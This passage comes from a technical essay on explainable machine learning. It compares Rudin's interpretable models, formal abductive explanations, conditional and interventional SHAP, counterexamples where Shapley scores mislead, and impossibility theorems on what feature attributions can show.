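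Mehmood and colleagues also asked three pathologists to assess 150 heatmaps, 15 of which accompanied wrong predictions. In nine of those 15 cases the pathologists reported less trust in the prediction after seeing the heatmap, and in the other six their trust stayed the same or rose. But they answered after learning the correct label, which alone could explain the lower trust in those nine cases. The paper's numbers are also inconsistent, because its overall results show trust falling in only about two of the 150 cases.

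### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She defines an explanation as a second model that imitates most of what the first one does. A perfect imitation would equal the original model, so nobody would need both. Any other explanation must sometimes be wrong. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a defendant has no way of knowing whether his case is in the other 10%.

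The first step of this argument is sound, but an approximation can be wrong in places and still be reliable for a particular question. The LIME surrogate in the worked example never matched the model exactly, but it correctly identified $x_2$ as the feature whose removal would lower the output more. An engineer who reads 200 explanations, 20 of them wrong, can still notice that a classifier often relies on snow, as long as the errors are not all biased in the same direction. The defendant has only one explanation, so Rudin's argument is much stronger for him than for the engineer.

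Rudin's second and more damaging argument is that an explanation's close agreement with a model's predictions does not prove that it shows how the model made them. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a surrogate model can use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS does not. Rudin would call many so-called explanations "summaries of predictions" instead.

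This objection applies mainly to conditional SHAP, which can assign importance to a feature that the model ignores, as in the postcode example. ProPublica used data on real defendants, whose race and criminal history are correlated, whereas LIME and interventional SHAP break such correlations by varying the features separately.

Rudin objects that heatmaps show which part of an image a network uses but not how the network uses it. In her example, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on a photograph of a husky. This shows why a heatmap for the correct class alone can mislead, though one picture cannot show how often this happens with Grad-CAM.

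Rudin offers a model with three rules as an alternative to COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only make companies report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

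Where such a model exists, people can read it directly, so they don't need to ask whether an explanation is faithful to it. Rudin believes such models usually exist for tables with meaningful columns, and Bordt and von Luxburg's comparison on four tabular datasets is consistent with this. For images, she acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains and that interpretability is much harder to define, so her case for replacement is weaker against Grad-CAM than against SHAP on credit data. She also concedes that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed a network that relied on the word "portable" printed on X-rays, which brings her close to the view that these methods are useful heuristics for finding faults.

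### Explanations with a guarantee

Marques-Silva and his colleagues want to replace LIME and SHAP with explanations that come with a proof. The basic notion, which Marques-Silva (2023) sets out in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, is the abductive explanation, a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. For an input $v$ with prediction $c$, a set of features $X$ gives this guarantee if

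$$\text{for every input } x:\quad \bigl(x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in X\bigr) \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = c$$

The set is minimal if removing any feature from it would break the guarantee.

Suppose a lender's model approves anyone who has a guarantor, and also anyone with both a high income and low debt. An applicant who meets all three conditions has two abductive explanations, the guarantor alone and the combination of income and debt. A feature is relevant if it appears in at least one abductive explanation, so all three are relevant. Another applicant has a high income and low debt but no guarantor. Income and debt now form the only abductive explanation, and the guarantor field is irrelevant, even though the model may read it. Relevancy is therefore a property of a single prediction, and a feature that is irrelevant for one applicant may determine the prediction for another.

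SHAP can mislead by this standard. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) presents models for which SHAP gives a relevant feature a score of zero and irrelevant features nonzero scores.

Marques-Silva also disputes Rudin's assumption that models such as decision trees explain themselves. Suppose the lender uses a tree that checks income first, then debt if income is high, and looks for a guarantor only if the applicant fails one of these checks. Someone with a high income, high debt and a guarantor goes through all three checks before being approved. The path through the tree lists three conditions, although the guarantor alone was enough for approval. Marques-Silva thinks the point of interpretability is to give succinct explanations, so the tree doesn't meet his standard. Rudin cares more about whether people can see how the variables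 work together, which a small tree shows.

An abductive explanation can be found with one check per feature. The software starts with every feature fixed and releases them one by one, fixing a feature again if the prediction could change without it. Each check can take a lot of computation because it has to rule out a different prediction for every combination of the released features' values. Thirty yes/no features have more than a billion combinations. For several families of models, including decision trees, algorithms can exploit the model's structure and finish in polynomial time. For others the problem is computationally hard. Oh cites proofs that such tasks are typically NP-hard or worse, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Marques-Silva himself names scaling to complex models as the best-known limitation of the approach.

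For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues therefore check the condition only on a sample of inputs. They use these checks to compute "corrected" SHAP scores, which keep Shapley's formula but change the value function to equal 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. For the first loan applicant, the guarantor would score 2/3, and income and debt 1/6 each. On images of handwritten digits, their software took 49 seconds on average, compared with 281 for SHAP. But checking a sample can't rule out an exception among the other inputs, so the faster method loses the guarantee that was supposed to set it apart.

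### The individual patient

In health care, much of the debate is about whether an explanation can help a doctor with an individual patient. Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current methods cannot do this. According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), their argument was that explanations may be useful for studying a model in general, but that users often cannot tell whether an explanation for a single patient is sensible and have to rely on intuition.

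Ghassemi's remedy differs from Rudin's. In a 2020 talk, summarized in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, she recommended using explanations to audit models for flaws and bias, and telling doctors when a model is likely to be wrong. She also cited an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors when the model was transparent than when it was a black box. If that result holds more widely, replacing black boxes with interpretable models won't by itself stop people from trusting models too much.

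Cinà and colleagues reply that the problem mostly concerns images. When a heatmap highlights a kidney, a viewer can't tell whether the network recognized the kidney or something else in the same place. With a health record, a doctor who sees high scores for body mass index and glucose can judge whether a prediction based on them makes medical sense. This is an advantage, but it only helps her judge whether the explanation is plausible, because she still can't tell from the scores whether the model used those features.

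### Where the three views disagree

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much error a court should accept. Much of it, however, depends on questions of fact:

- Does a SHAP score measure how important a feature was to a prediction? Defenders point to the uniqueness proof, and Marques-Silva and his colleagues to relevant features that score zero.
- What can a user infer from the scores about how the model will respond to a changed input? Impossibility theorems suggest that for some models the answer may be no more than a guess would provide.
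- Do repeated runs, and different methods, pick out the same features? An engineer can test several candidates, but a rejected applicant needs one dependable answer.
- Does a Grad-CAM heatmap change when the network's reasons change?
- If experimenters plant a shortcut in a model, how often do the methods find it, and how often do they raise a false alarm? The heuristic view can tolerate false alarms more easily than misses.
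- Are people better at predicting a model's output or finding its errors with explanations than with its predictions alone?
- Do explanations lead to better decisions, or mainly to more trust?
- How often can an interpretable model match a black box in accuracy? Rudin's proposed rule would change little if the answer were "rarely".

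## Whether a Shapley value measures a feature's importance

Shapley's uniqueness proof applies only once someone has chosen a value function, the rule that assigns a value to the model's output when some features are unknown. A different value function gives different scores that satisfy the same axioms. Sarpong and Commey think choosing the value function is often the most consequential decision an analyst makes in a Shapley-based attribution.

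### Two answers for a model that reads one feature

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the effect with a model that uses only its first feature, $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1$. In the data, both features are 0 half the time and both are 1 the other half. At the input (1,1) the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so the two features' scores must add up to the difference, 1/2.

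| Known features | Value under conditional SHAP | Value under interventional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only where $x_2$ alone is known. Conditional SHAP accounts for the fact that $x_2 = 1$ implies $x_1 = 1$, so the expected output rises to 1. Interventional SHAP fills in $x_1$ from the background data regardless of $x_2$, so the expected output stays at 1/2. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders gives both features 1/4 under conditional SHAP, but 1/2 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$ under interventional SHAP.

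Conditional SHAP therefore gives half the credit to a feature the model never uses. The null-player axiom still holds, because it applies to the value function rather than the model. Adding $x_2$ changes the value under conditional SHAP, so $x_2$ is not a null player. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list several value functions in use and conclude that their variety makes the uniqueness result meaningless.

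They also trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features of 442 patients. The model used only three of the features, but conditional SHAP gave non-zero scores to the other seven. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features received identical scores. With the noise, no two patients have the same value for any feature, so any single value identifies the patient in the training data. The first feature in the order in which features are added is then credited with the whole difference from the average prediction, and each feature comes first equally often.

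Software can avoid this by treating patients with similar values as matches, but the scores then depend on how similar the values must be. With $d$ features, an exact calculation would need $2^d$ distributions. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) calls the need to estimate these distributions a disadvantage of conditional SHAP.

### True to the model or true to the data

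Janzing and colleagues argue that interventional SHAP is the right version. They distinguish an applicant's real income from the number in the income field of the model's input. Real income may be related to postcode, but changing the number in one field does not change the number in the other. Because the inputs cause the output, the software should measure the effect of one input by varying the others independently of it. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's shortcut was correct and the conditional definition it approximated was wrong. Janzing and colleagues wanted to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately.

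According to Sarpong and Commey, Aas, Jullum and Løland, by contrast, opposed using interventional SHAP for risk management. They argued that it runs the model on combinations of values that never occur in the data, which can give highly correlated features implausibly large scores.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) argues that the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on the application. For a linear model, a feature's interventional score is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, $\phi_i = \beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. The paper gives the example of the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at (1,1,1), where the features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The interventional scores are 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have correlation $\rho$ and $x_1$ is independent of both, the conditional scores of $x_2$ and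 $x_3$ are $2 + \rho/2$ and $3 - \rho/2$. As the correlation approaches 1, both scores approach 2.5, although the model still puts more weight on $x_3$.

Two experiments illustrate when each version works better. In the first, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they set the highest-scoring features to their average values, one after another, and measured how much the predicted log odds of default fell. The fall was much larger when they chose the features by interventional score. But the log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, so the interventional score is exactly the change from setting a feature to its mean, which is what the test measured. The test also relied on applicants being able to change any field without affecting the others, which is unrealistic.

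The second experiment was about finding causes in the world. The researchers took gene measurements from leukaemia patients, chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then trained a Lasso model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Ranking genes by conditional scores found more of the 40 at every position in the list, because conditional SHAP gives credit to genes the model left out. The researchers could also spread the credit by training an Elastic Net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated genes.

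Conditional SHAP can also help an auditor. Applied to a model of five-year mortality trained without body mass index, it still assigned weight to the index, because the index is correlated with features that the model did use. The same effect could reveal that a lender's model relies on proxies for a protected attribute, though Chen and colleagues acknowledge that simply checking correlations could reveal this too. For most model explanations, they recommend being true to the model, which means using interventional SHAP.

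### Impossible inputs and duplicate features

Interventional SHAP has its own problem, because it can depend on the model's outputs at inputs that never occur. For the model that reads one feature, these inputs are (1,0) and (0,1), and training does not constrain the model there. If the output at (1,0) were 10 instead of 1, with every other output unchanged, the model would behave exactly as before on all real data. But its interventional scores at (1,1), with the real data as background, would change from 1/2 and 0 to 2.75 and −2.25. These scores correctly describe the function, but they would be useless to someone who wants to know how it treats real applicants.

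Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the more realistic example of a table whose third column is the product of the first two. Changing that column alone almost always creates an impossible row. They also cite an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real inputs but not on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP uses, so the explanations look fair.

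Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22, because conditional SHAP avoids impossible inputs but depends on which features the analyst lists. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, $A$ and $B$, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, each has a conditional score of 0.375. If the analyst adds a column $C$ that is an exact copy of $B$, the score of $A$ rises to 0.417, while $B$ and $C$ get 0.167 each, or 0.333 together. $A$ now seems more important than $B$ and $C$ combined, although the model's predictions have not changed. If $B$ is a protected attribute and $C$ a seemingly neutral proxy for it, two fairness audits of the same model can produce different scores depending on whether they include $C$.

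Frye and colleagues propose a remedy that uses causal knowledge to add causes before their effects and gives up the symmetry axiom. In the one-feature example, if $x_2$ causes $x_1$, then $x_2$ comes first and receives the whole 1/2, while $x_1$, the only feature the model uses, receives zero. That may be useful to someone studying the world, but it describes the model poorly. Kumar and colleagues consider it a significant limitation that the scores depend so heavily on prior causal knowledge.

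Sarpong and Commey describe a compromise that keeps the interventional approach but fills in unknown features only with realistic combinations. This doesn't help when features are perfectly dependent, because the only realistic way to complete $x_2 = 1$ is with $x_1 = 1$, and the scores go back to 1/4 each.

### Do the axioms suit explanation?

Kumar and colleagues also question the axioms. The uniqueness proof needs all of them, so the case for Shapley values requires a good reason for each one. Sundararajan and Najmi justify efficiency as part of the problem's framing, since the aim is to attribute the whole difference in output. They defend linearity by arguing that an attribution forces the model into a linear form anyway, so it should at least preserve any linear structure the model has.

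These arguments are reasonable for an additive model but less convincing for the product $x_1x_2$, whose effect belongs to neither feature alone. Splitting that effect evenly does not describe anything the model does with one feature, even though an even split is a fair way to divide money between two partners. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the game-theoretic formulation does not match what people want explanations for, and they advise using it only in narrow settings where the scores have a clear interpretation. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) still considers it ambiguous whether Shapley values measure feature importance.

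Even symmetry is disputed. Janzing and colleagues discuss an example from Sundararajan and Najmi in which the model is $x_1 + x_2$ and each feature is 1 or 2. If 90% of people have $x_1 = 2$ and 50% have $x_2 = 2$, a person with both values at 2 gets scores of 0.1 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry, because the model treats the features identically. Janzing and colleagues find it sensible, because a common value explains little of why a prediction differs from the average, and a value exactly at the mean explains none of it. On their reading, a SHAP score measures how much a feature contributes to that difference, which is narrower than most people's idea of importance.

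### A decisive feature with a score of zero

Since 2023, Marques-Silva and his colleagues have developed an objection that applies to both conditional and interventional SHAP. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) presents a regression tree with two features, each 0 or 1. The tree returns 1 if $x_1 = 1$. If $x_1 = 0$, it returns 3/2 when $x_2 = 1$ and −1/2 when $x_2 = 0$. All four inputs are equally likely, so the features are independent and both versions of SHAP give the same scores.

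At (1,1) the output is 1. Fixing $x_1$ alone guarantees it, so $x_1$ is the only abductive explanation, and $x_2$ is irrelevant. The tree does not even read $x_2$ for this input. The SHAP calculation has four terms, each with a weight of 1/2:

| Feature added | Already known | Expected output | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | Nothing | From 3/4 to 1 | +1/8 |
| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | From 5/4 to 1 | −1/8 |
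| $x_2$ | Nothing | From 3/4 to 5/4 | +1/4 |
| $x_2$ | $x_1$ | From 1 to 1 | 0 |

The two terms for $x_1$ cancel, so its score is 0, while $x_2$ gets 1/4. But changing $x_1$ alone moves the output from 1 to 3/2, and changing $x_2$ alone leaves it at 1, which is the opposite of what a reader who takes these scores as importance would expect.

SHAP interaction values, which Lundberg and colleagues proposed, would show the cancellation. They would give $x_1$ an effect of 1/4, $x_2$ an effect of 1/2 and the interaction between the two −1/2. The usual chart, with one bar per feature, doesn't distinguish an unused feature from one whose effects cancel.

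Using a single reference input does not fix the problem either. Sundararajan and Najmi recommend Baseline Shapley, which sets unknown features to their values in one chosen reference. Létoffé and colleagues apply it to a model that returns 1 if $x_1 = 1$ and $2x_2$ otherwise. At (1,1), with (0,0) as the reference, $x_1$ scores 0 and $x_2$ scores 1, even though $x_1 = 1$ alone fixes the output. In a 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues construct continuous models with the same problem, so the problem does not depend on the sudden jumps of a decision tree.

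*Explainability is Not a Game*, by Marques-Silva and Huang, illustrates the objection with a college that predicts how many extracurricular activities its students will take up. Two decision trees both predict one activity for every honours student. For other students they predict none, except for those who study arts. The first tree predicts four activities for arts students from rural homes and seven for those from urban homes, while the second predicts two and three. For an urban honours student of science, the trees make the same prediction but have very different SHAP scores:

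| Feature | First tree | Second tree |
|---|---|---|
| Honours student | 0 | 0.28 |
| Urban home | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Studies science | −0.50 | −0.22 |

The calculation shows where the change in ranking comes from, although Marques-Silva and Huang call the reason inscrutable. In the first tree, the average prediction is 1.42, and learning first that the student is in the honours programme lowers it to 1. If we already know that she studies science, the average is 0.5, and learning that she is in the honours programme raises it to 1. Over all the orders, these rises and falls cancel exactly. They don't cancel in the second tree, because the predictions for the arts students who pull up the average are smaller. The importance of her honours status therefore depends on predictions for students who are neither in the honours programme nor studying science.

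### How often this happens

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, came across the problem while comparing the SHAP software's estimates with exact values. To see how common it was, they examined all 65,534 non-constant Boolean functions of four variables, which take four yes/no inputs and return yes or no.

*Explainability is Not a Game* reports that in over 99% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a non-zero score for at least one input. In more than 55%, an irrelevant feature scored higher than a relevant one, ignoring signs. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature had the highest score. None of the functions had the complete reversal seen in the first college tree, where every relevant feature scores zero and every irrelevant feature has a non-zero score.

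The 99% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a function counts if an irrelevant feature gets even a tiny score for just one of the 16 inputs. The figure also covers every possible way of assigning outputs to those inputs, and most of the resulting functions look nothing like a model trained on real data. The 55% figure is more worrying because it concerns the ranking of features, which users rely on most, but it has the same weaknesses as an estimate of how often the problem occurs in practice.

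*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports misleading scores for some publicly available classifiers, in response to the complaint about toy examples. It adds that if the problem were confined to toy examples, researchers should identify the families of models for which SHAP is safe. The additive models that Bordt and von Luxburg studied are one candidate. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of variables, there are Boolean functions in which irrelevant features outrank relevant ones, but it does not show how common such functions are.

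### Corrected scores

The critics want to keep Shapley's formula. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the faults entirely to the value function. The critics' corrected value function is 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. For the regression tree at (1,1), adding $x_1$ always raises this value from 0 to 1 and adding $x_2$ never changes it, so $x_1$ scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that with this value function a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which comes from research on databases, suggests a wider family of measures that might also avoid the problem.

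However, the corrected scores are never negative, so they cannot show that a feature counted against the prediction. They also ignore the size of an effect. An example is $f = x_1 + 0.001x_2$ at (1,1), again with all four inputs equally likely. Guaranteeing the exact output requires both features, so each gets a corrected score of 1/2, although the effect of $x_1$ is a thousand times larger. SHAP gives them 0.5 and 0.0005.

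The user can avoid this by ignoring small changes in output, but then the scores depend on what counts as small. In the regression tree, if changes of up to 1/2 do not count, $x_2 = 1$ is also enough to guarantee the prediction, and the corrected scores become 1/2 each. The corrected scores can also be harder to compute, since computing them is NP-hard for some logical circuits whose ordinary SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time.

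A smaller correction keeps ordinary SHAP but replaces the model's output with 1 if it matches the original prediction and 0 if it doesn't. Létoffé and colleagues tried this on six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs in total. The standard software gave an irrelevant feature a larger absolute score than a relevant one in 43 cases, and the modified version did so in none. For the regression tree, the modified version gives $x_1$ a score of 1/2 and $x_2$ a score of 0. Much of the trouble in these examples came from averaging the model's different outputs for other inputs. The modification doesn't remove the faults found in Boolean functions.

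In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues compare the rankings from SHAP with those from the corrected scores on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and emphasizes the top three features. The average overlap was 0.84 for a decision tree on iris flower data, but 0.05 for boosted trees on one tabular dataset and 0 for a neural network on handwritten digits. They see essentially no correlation, which overstates the result given the 0.84. The digits are also a harsh test, because an image has hundreds of pixels that could rank among the top few. Low overlap doesn't show which ranking is better, but it does show that different features often rank highest under the two kinds of score on real datasets, so users need to know which question they are asking.

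### Departure from the average

The best reply to the counterexamples is that SHAP measures something different from an abductive explanation. SHAP divides the difference between the model's output and its average output among the features. The regression tree's average output is 3/4 and its output at (1,1) is 1, so the difference is 1/4. Knowing $x_1$ sometimes raises the expected output and sometimes lowers it by the same amount, so its share is zero. An abductive explanation ignores the average and identifies features whose values are enough to guarantee the output.

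A simple additive model strengthens the reply. Let $f = x_1 + x_2$, where each feature is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and take the input (2,3). SHAP gives $x_1$ a score of 0, because 2 is its average value, and gives $x_2$ a score of 1. By the critics' standard this is a failure, because $x_1$ must be fixed to guarantee an output of 5, which makes it relevant. But if $x_1$ were an applicant's income, a score of 0 would be a sensible way to show that her income is average and did not move her prediction away from the average. If every relevant feature had to have a non-zero score, SHAP would count as misleading even for additive models, where it recovers each feature's effect.

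The two questions are related, though. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) cites a result by Watson and colleagues that each term in the Shapley formula measures how sufficient a feature is when added to a particular set of other features. The terms for $x_1$ in the regression tree are +1/8 and −1/8, which shows that $x_1$ matters, but they add up to a Shapley value of zero.

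So the reply defends the arithmetic but not the label "feature importance", which software and papers commonly give to SHAP scores. Létoffé and colleagues can cite earlier work on Shapley explanations that interprets a score of zero as no contribution. A user who interpreted the regression tree's scores that way would dismiss the one feature that determined the output.

Published defences do not always address this point. Chen and colleagues reply to Kumar and colleagues that each value function is meaningful in the right context, but their paper appeared before the counterexamples. Létoffé and colleagues quote a more recent defence, which acknowledges that some studies have found limitations but points to SHAP's record of discoveries in science, engineering and business, and the original paper's more than 34,000 citations. They rightly answer that popularity cannot establish rigour. A discovery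 that experiments later confirmed is evidence that SHAP can suggest good hypotheses, but a method can do that without measuring what each feature did in a particular prediction.

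## What an attribution can prove about a model

Two sets of theorems show that SHAP scores alone do not justify some conclusions users may draw about sufficiently flexible models. For example, an applicant cannot conclude from a positive score for income alone that earning more would raise her chances, and a radiologist cannot conclude from a score of zero for a watermark that the network ignores it.

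### Reading a score as a test

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, treat reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. Suppose a user wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls as income increases, within a small range around an applicant's current income. She sees only the attribution and applies some rule to it, such as "a positive score means that the output rises". Let $h(\phi)$ be the probability that she answers "falls" after seeing the attribution $\phi$. If $\mathcal{F}_0$ contains the models whose output rises and $\mathcal{F}_1$ those whose output falls, then

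$$\text{specificity} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0}\bigl[1 - h(\phi_f)\bigr], \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\phi_f)$$

Specificity is a rule's chance of being right about a rising model, and sensitivity is its chance of being right about a falling one. Each is calculated for the rising or falling model on which the rule does worst. A perfect rule scores 1 on both. The two scores add up to 1 for any rule that ignores the attribution, such as flipping a coin (0.5 on both) or always answering "falls" (sensitivity 1, specificity 0). Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the class of models is rich enough and the attribution method is complete and linear, no rule can score a total above 1.

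A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, a property called the efficiency axiom. "Linear" here means that if a model adds up a separate curve for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own curve. Interventional SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

The proof exploits the fact that SHAP compares the applicant with people who may be very different from her. Take a model that uses only income. Completeness and linearity then leave just one possible score,

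$$\phi = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

where $X$ is the income of a random person in the background data. Suppose the applicant earns €50,000 and gets 60 points. The background consists of one person earning €20,000 and another earning €80,000, who both get 40. The score for income is 60 − 40 = 20. Between €45,000 and €55,000, the output could rise steadily from 55 to 65 or fall from 65 to 55, and the score would be 20 either way. No rule that sees only the score can tell these two models apart. If the two people in the background got 80 points instead, both models would have a score of −20, although nothing had changed near the applicant.

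Bilodeau and colleagues prove in general that any score is compatible with any model behaviour near the applicant. They assume that the feature varies continuously and that at least some background data lies outside the range that interests the user. They also assume that the class of models includes functions made of a few straight pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent.

By the same argument, a score of zero does not show that the model ignores a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a study in which Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to examine the eligibility criteria of cancer trials. Liu and colleagues took values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the measured benefit of the treatment. The theorem shows that the values could not establish this, but not that the conclusion was wrong for any particular criterion.

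These definitions judge a rule by the worst model in the class, so a rule that worked for 99% of models would still fail. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculate how often the score has the wrong sign across a family of simple curves. One example is $f(x) = ax^2 - x$ at $x = 1$, where $a$ is drawn from the standard normal distribution. The slope at 1 is $2a - 1$, which is positive if $a$ is above 0.5. If half the background inputs are −0.87 and half are 0.87, the SHAP score is about $0.24a - 1$, which is positive only if $a$ is above 4.1. For any $a$ in between, the output rises but the score is negative, and this happens about 31% of the time. This rate depends heavily on the background, and if all the background inputs were 0.87, the signs would differ only about 1% of the time.

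### Tests on trained networks

Attributions might work better on trained models than the theorem suggests. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then checked whether the attributions could be used to determine two things: whether increasing the feature raised the output more than decreasing it did, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

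SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost all of these tests. On the tabular data, LIME, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better than guessing, but they often failed too. On the images, every method performed close to chance.

These results are more damaging for SHAP on tables than for any method on images, because each image "feature" was a single pixel and people normally look at whole regions of a heatmap. LIME's good results may not carry over to the standard software, because Bilodeau and colleagues ran LIME with small random changes to the numerical values, and the standard software alters inputs in other ways. SHAP was also at a disadvantage because the tests were about small changes, but users do ask about such changes. For example, a rejected applicant wants to know what would happen if she earned a little more, which is not what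 SHAP measures.

### Asking the model directly

Someone who can run the model can test whether its output depends on a feature instead of inferring this from an attribution score. She can try random values of the feature within the range she cares about and check whether the output changes. If the output doesn't depend on the feature anywhere in that range, the test will never wrongly report that it does.

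It can miss an effect, but she can calculate how likely that is if she knows a limit $L$ on how fast the output can change. An output that moves by $\varepsilon$ needs a stretch of at least $\varepsilon/L$ to do so. If the range has width $\delta$, the chance that $n$ random values all miss this stretch is at most

$$\Bigl(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^n$$

With $L = 1$, a range of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, eleven tries are enough to detect the effect more than 90% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind and extend it to several features at once, where the number of runs needed rises steeply. For ten pixels under a watermark and an effect of the same size, they estimate about 20,000 runs of the model. Knowing $L$ does not solve the problem for SHAP, because their impossibility theorem still holds for models whose output can change only at a limited rate.

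The weak point of direct testing is that it depends on $L$, which users rarely know. If $L$ were 100 instead of 1, the single-feature test would need about 1,150 tries. But even without a guarantee, every try establishes a fact about the model, whereas more precise SHAP values would not help with this question.

### What an explanation rules out

Bilodeau and colleagues begin with a specific question about the model. Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation lets the user rule out any pattern of predictions at all. They start with a class $\mathcal{F}$ of models that she considers possible, such as all decision trees. When she learns the prediction $f(x_0)$ for an input $x_0$, she can discard every model that disagrees with it. When she also learns the explanation $\mathcal{E}(f,x_0)$, she can discard every model that would have a different explanation:

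$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g,x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f,x_0)\}$$

Now take a random sample $S$ of inputs and list every combination of predictions that the models in each set could make on it. The explanation is informative if there is some chance of drawing a sample on which the second list lacks a combination that the first one contains:

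$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr) > 0$$

For example, suppose the user knows that the model is a straight line. The prediction at $x_0$ gives her one point on the line and the gradient gives her the slope, so together they determine every other prediction. But suppose the model might have tiny wiggles, too small to matter in practice. The slope at $x_0$ may be that of a wiggle, so the gradient doesn't rule out any predictions on a random sample.

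More generally, Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative only if either there is a limit on how quickly they can change or the explanation includes a region around the input in which the gradient is guaranteed to be stable. Limiting the size of the gradient is not enough, because it can still change abruptly from one point to the next.

SHAP needs a similar restriction. Günther and colleagues prove that interventional SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The scores at $x_0$ depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with $x_0$. If the features are continuous, a random sample will almost certainly contain no such inputs. A deep enough tree can put each sampled input in its own tiny leaf and predict anything there, while keeping the same scores at $x_0$. SHAP is informative for trees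 with a known maximum depth, because the number of leaves is limited. A tree with a maximum depth of 6, for example, has at most 64 leaves, so it can't give every input in a large enough sample its own leaf.

The negative result holds even for additive models that use a tree of unlimited depth for each feature. This is compatible with the proof that SHAP recovers each feature's effect in an additive model. The score correctly shows how much an income of €41,250 contributes compared with the average, but not what €41,251 would contribute, because the model's income curve could jump in between. Günther and colleagues prove the same result for any finite number of explanations, so an analyst who plots the scores of 1,000 applicants still can't rule out jumps between the points. She may have good reason to think them unlikely, but the definition counts only what the user can exclude with certainty.

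The theorems also cover two other kinds of explanation. An anchor is a rule such as "income below €30,000 and no guarantor", together with the share of people covered by the rule who get the same decision. A counterfactual is a changed input that gets a different decision. For decision trees, the results are:

| Explanation | Unlimited depth | Known maximum depth |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | Uninformative | Informative |
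| Anchor with some exceptions | Uninformative | Informative |
| Anchor with no exceptions | Informative | Informative |
| Any counterfactual | Uninformative | Informative |
| Nearest possible counterfactual | Informative | Informative |

The two explanations that work at any depth come with a guarantee about a whole region of inputs. An anchor without exceptions means the same decision for everyone it covers, and the nearest counterfactual shows that no smaller change would have altered the decision. This supports Marques-Silva's case for explanations backed by a proof. But practical software usually searches for counterfactuals by trial and error, so it can't guarantee that the one it finds is the nearest.

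### How far the theorems reach

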